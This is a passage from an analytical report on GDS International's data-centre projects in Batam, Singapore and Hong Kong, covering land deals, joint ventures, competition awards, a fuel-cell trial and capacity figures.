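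The park is in a special economic zone, where Indonesia offers exemptions from income tax, value-added tax, import and excise duties, and the sales tax on luxury goods. Relief from import duties could be valuable to a company that builds with imported equipment, as GDS did in Johor. GDS did not say which exemptions it had obtained or how long they would last.

The Indonesian government was aiming for 150 to 400 MW of data centres in the 167-hectare park, and one of the park's executives said about 20 data-centre companies were interested in building there.

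When GDS announced the land deal, it also said it had signed a cooperation agreement with a major Chinese cloud company, which it did not name. GDS was to be the company's main data-centre provider in the region. GDS did not mention an order for space in Batam.

GDS held a ground-breaking ceremony in July 2022. Huang and Khoo attended, as did the chairman of Citramas Group, which developed the park, and an official from BP Batam, the local development authority. GDS expected the campus to be running by 2024, according to W.Media's *GDS Announces Latest Hyperscale Data Centre in Nongsa with Ground-breaking Ceremony* (2022).

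GDS started construction in Batam in the fourth quarter of 2023, at least 14 months after the ceremony. At Nusajaya, it took about as long to get from ground-breaking to opening. In its annual report for 2022, published in April 2023, GDS said it was still "progressing preparations to commence construction" in Batam. The same report lists 10,000 sqm in Southeast Asia as held for future development, which matches the size of the Batam plan.

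GDS also started small, with a first phase of 2,274 sqm, less than a quarter of the planned floor area. At the original design's power density, that area would support about 6 MW.

GDS did not explain the delay, but a lack of customers is the most likely reason. GDS won its first order for Nusajaya within about five months of the ceremony there, but it announced no order for Batam in 2022 or 2023. When it reported the start of construction in Batam, it gave no figure for space already sold, although it did for a Shanghai project it started in the same quarter.

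GDSI's totals are consistent with this. At the end of 2023 it had 55,347 sqm in service and under construction, and customers had committed to 52,033 sqm. That left 3,314 sqm unsold across all its sites, and the first phase in Batam could account for more than two-thirds of it. GDS was also already building in Johor and had plenty of room to grow there, so a customer that wanted space near Singapore could probably get it sooner in Johor than in Batam.

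### The Indonesian joint venture

GDS began building in Batam in the same quarter that it signed a joint venture with the Indonesia Investment Authority (INA), a sovereign wealth fund that the Indonesian government launched in late 2020 with US$5 billion. Sharing the cost with INA may have helped GDS to go ahead without a large order.

The two sides announced their plans around 1 September 2023 and signed a definitive agreement on 16 October at the China-Indonesia Business Forum, with President Joko Widodo as a witness. Baker McKenzie, a law firm that advised INA, said both partners would use the venture to invest in data centres across Indonesia, starting with the Batam campus.

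The partners did not announce how much each would invest or how they would divide the shares. INA (2023) gave no financial terms in its statement on the partnership, so it is unclear how much of any profit from Batam would go to GDSI, or whether INA had paid in any money by the end of 2023.

Since 2019, GDS had signed two agreements with GIC, a Singaporean sovereign wealth fund, to own data centres built for particular customers. GDS was to hold 10% of the ventures under the first agreement and 51% under the second, signed in 2021, while earning fees for managing the buildings. The deal with INA may be similar, but the ownership split is hard to predict from two GIC agreements that differ so much.

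GDS and INA emphasised different benefits. Huang talked about connecting Batam with the projects in Singapore and Johor, whereas INA's chief executive, Ridha Wirakusumah, stressed "data onshoring", or keeping Indonesian data in Indonesia, according to Data Center Dynamics. One campus can serve both purposes, but GDS chose Batam for its closeness to Singapore, and that closeness is of little use to a company that mainly needs to store data for Indonesian users. This may be why the agreement covers all of Indonesia.

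The planned capacity in Batam has since grown to 72 MW, more than two and a half times the original figure, according to Mingtiandi. INA has also invested in DayOne itself.

### Singapore's competition for new capacity

GDS's international headquarters had been in Singapore since 2021, but the company had never built a data centre there. Its largest shareholder, STT GDC, already ran seven. Singapore's pause on new data centres had kept newcomers out, and the pilot competition that the government opened in July 2022 was GDS's first chance to apply.

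EDB and IMDA (2022), the two government agencies in charge, judged applications on three broad criteria:

- **Sustainability.** A winner had to earn the Platinum rating under Singapore's Green Mark scheme for data centres, as well as meet the 1.3 limit on energy use. It also had to use efficient servers and explain how it would cut carbon emissions. The agencies suggested hydrogen and solar panels on buildings as examples.
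- **Connectivity.** Applicants could show how they would strengthen Singapore's position as a hub for data centres and international networks.
- **Economic benefit.** Applicants had to state how much they would invest and spend, and what other business they would bring to Singapore, such as research and development.

The agencies did not publish weights for the criteria, so an operator with an efficient design could lose to one that promised more investment or better network connections.

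The agencies received more than 20 proposals and announced four winners on 14 July 2023: GDS, the American companies Equinix and Microsoft, and a consortium of ByteDance and the Australian data-centre operator AirTrunk. Analysts had expected at most three winners and 60 MW, according to Mingtiandi, but the agencies awarded about 80 MW. Although ByteDance bid with AirTrunk, it later became DayOne's largest customer.

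EDB gave its reasons for choosing the four proposals as a group and did not say what each company had proposed. The reasons included extensive liquid cooling, more capacity on submarine cables, computing power for AI, and links to data centres outside Singapore that would add to the country's own capacity. GDS was about to open a liquid-cooled campus in Johor and had land in Batam, so it could offer at least the liquid cooling and the links abroad. Its foreign sites probably helped it win.

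### What GDS won

The award was provisional, and the agencies did not say how they had divided the 80 MW. An equal split would give each winner 20 MW. DayOne later designed a 20 MW building to use the award, so GDS probably received 20 MW.

The 20 MW in Singapore was less than the capacity of the first building at Nusajaya, but Singapore was the only part of SIJORI that GDS had been missing.

In March 2024, Huang told analysts that GDS had shortlisted a couple of sites for the data centre and hoped to open it by the end of 2026.

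On the same call, however, Newman listed Singapore among the locations of GDSI's 330 MW "in service or under construction". GDS had not yet chosen a site there, so the 330 MW probably included some projects that it had not started. The floor area also suggests this. Fitting 330 MW into the 55,347 sqm that GDSI had in service and under construction at the end of 2023 would have required about 6 kilowatts per square metre, compared with 2.3 in the first Johor building. New projects in early 2024 could explain part of the gap, but GDS would have had to start a lot of work in three months.

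DayOne has since broken ground on the 20 MW building and scheduled the first phase to be ready in 2026, but it is unclear whether that phase has opened. The company was not among the winners of Singapore's second competition. According to the law firm Pinsent Masons, the agencies provisionally allocated 50 MW each to Digital Realty, Equinix, Keppel and STT GDC.

### The fuel-cell trial

On 4 September 2023, GDS announced that it would test fuel cells at its future Singapore data centre with SK ecoplant, an energy and environment company in South Korea's SK Group. A fuel cell produces electricity from a chemical reaction without burning the fuel. The trial would use solid oxide fuel cells, which run at high temperatures and can use hydrogen or natural gas. Bloom Energy, an American manufacturer and partner of SK ecoplant, would supply the technology.

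GDS and SK ecoplant eventually aimed to run the data centre mainly on "green" hydrogen, made with renewable electricity. They planned to start with a small installation of fuel cells running on natural gas, and would consider expanding it once the region had enough hydrogen, the infrastructure to deliver it and suitable regulations. Fuel cells that run on natural gas still emit carbon dioxide, so the first stage would mainly be a test of whether the equipment could power a data centre reliably.

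GDS also planned a second pilot, using electricity that energy companies would generate in Singapore from imported hydrogen. It did not name the companies.

The trial fits the rules of the competition, in which the agencies named hydrogen as one way to cut emissions. Singapore also hopes to meet up to half of its electricity demand with low-carbon hydrogen by 2050. GDS may have offered the trial as part of its bid, but it announced the project only after winning. At the end of 2023 the trial was still a plan, since GDS had no site for the cells. DayOne kept fuel cells in the design of the 20 MW building.

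### Hong Kong: the first to open

GDS's Hong Kong projects are older than GDSI. In 2018 GDS bought an industrial property to convert into a data centre, and in 2019 it bought land for a second. Almost all land in Hong Kong belongs to the government, and the leases on these two sites run until June 2047.

Hong Kong 1 was the first data centre that GDSI opened, a few months before Nusajaya. Its first phase entered service between April and June 2023, according to GDS's *Announcement of the Second Quarter 2023 Results* (2023). This was about five years after GDS bought the property, compared with just over two years in Johor. Customers were moving into Hong Kong 1 by the fourth quarter.

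The first phase in Hong Kong was small, at 2,420 sqm. GDS had another 12,080 sqm under construction there at the end of 2023. Together these come to 14,500 sqm, almost exactly the area it had under construction there a year earlier, so it seems to have started no new projects in Hong Kong during 2023.

In the fourth quarter a global cloud company ordered all of the second project, Hong Kong 2. This was the only large order GDS won outside mainland China that quarter. In March 2024 GDS described both Hong Kong projects as effectively sold out under long-term, binding contracts. The Hong Kong 2 order is the best evidence from the first two years that GDSI could fill a whole project without a Chinese customer. It is weaker evidence that GDSI could do the same in Southeast Asia, where GDS was a newcomer and its first large customer was Chinese.

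GDS did not announce the power capacity of the two projects. At the group's average density of about 2.2 kilowatts per square metre, 14,500 sqm would provide around 32 MW. GDS held a further 14,482 sqm in Hong Kong for future development. This space was presumably for later projects, since GDS counts space as sold only once it is in service or under construction.

On 5 November 2026, DayOne obtained a bank loan of HK$1.86 billion (about US$237 million) to refinance and expand its data-centre project in Hong Kong, 智东西 reported.

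### Why Hong Kong belonged to GDS International

Hong Kong was part of GDSI because it is outside mainland China. Huang told analysts that the company had started its foreign expansion with two regional hubs, Hong Kong and the area around Singapore, and that both were among the world's ten largest data-centre markets.

The arrangement also had a legal advantage, although GDS did not give it as a reason. China restricts foreign investment in companies that hold the telecommunications licences GDS needs on the mainland, so GDS controls some of its mainland companies through contracts instead of owning their shares. Hong Kong has its own legal system, and GDSI could own data centres there directly. This made it simpler for outside investors to buy into GDSI.

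In the text of its annual report for 2022, GDS listed Hong Kong with Shanghai, Beijing and its other main Chinese markets, but in the table of data centres it put the Hong Kong projects under "International". A year later it left Hong Kong out of the list. GDS also rented some space in other companies' data centres in Hong Kong and Macau, and continued to count it with the mainland.

GDSI's totals overstate how much GDS had in Southeast Asia because they include Hong Kong. Hong Kong accounted for 10% of GDSI's floor area in service at the end of 2023, but 39% of the area under construction and 29% of the area held for future development.

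| | Date secured | Planned capacity | Status at the end of 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Batam | Land acquired in November 2021 | 28 MW, about 10,000 sqm | 2,274 sqm under construction |
| Singapore | Provisional award in July 2023 | About 20 MW (estimate) | No site chosen |
| Hong Kong | First two sites bought in 2018 and 2019 | About 32 MW (estimate), 14,500 sqm in the first two projects | 2,420 sqm in service and 12,080 sqm under construction |
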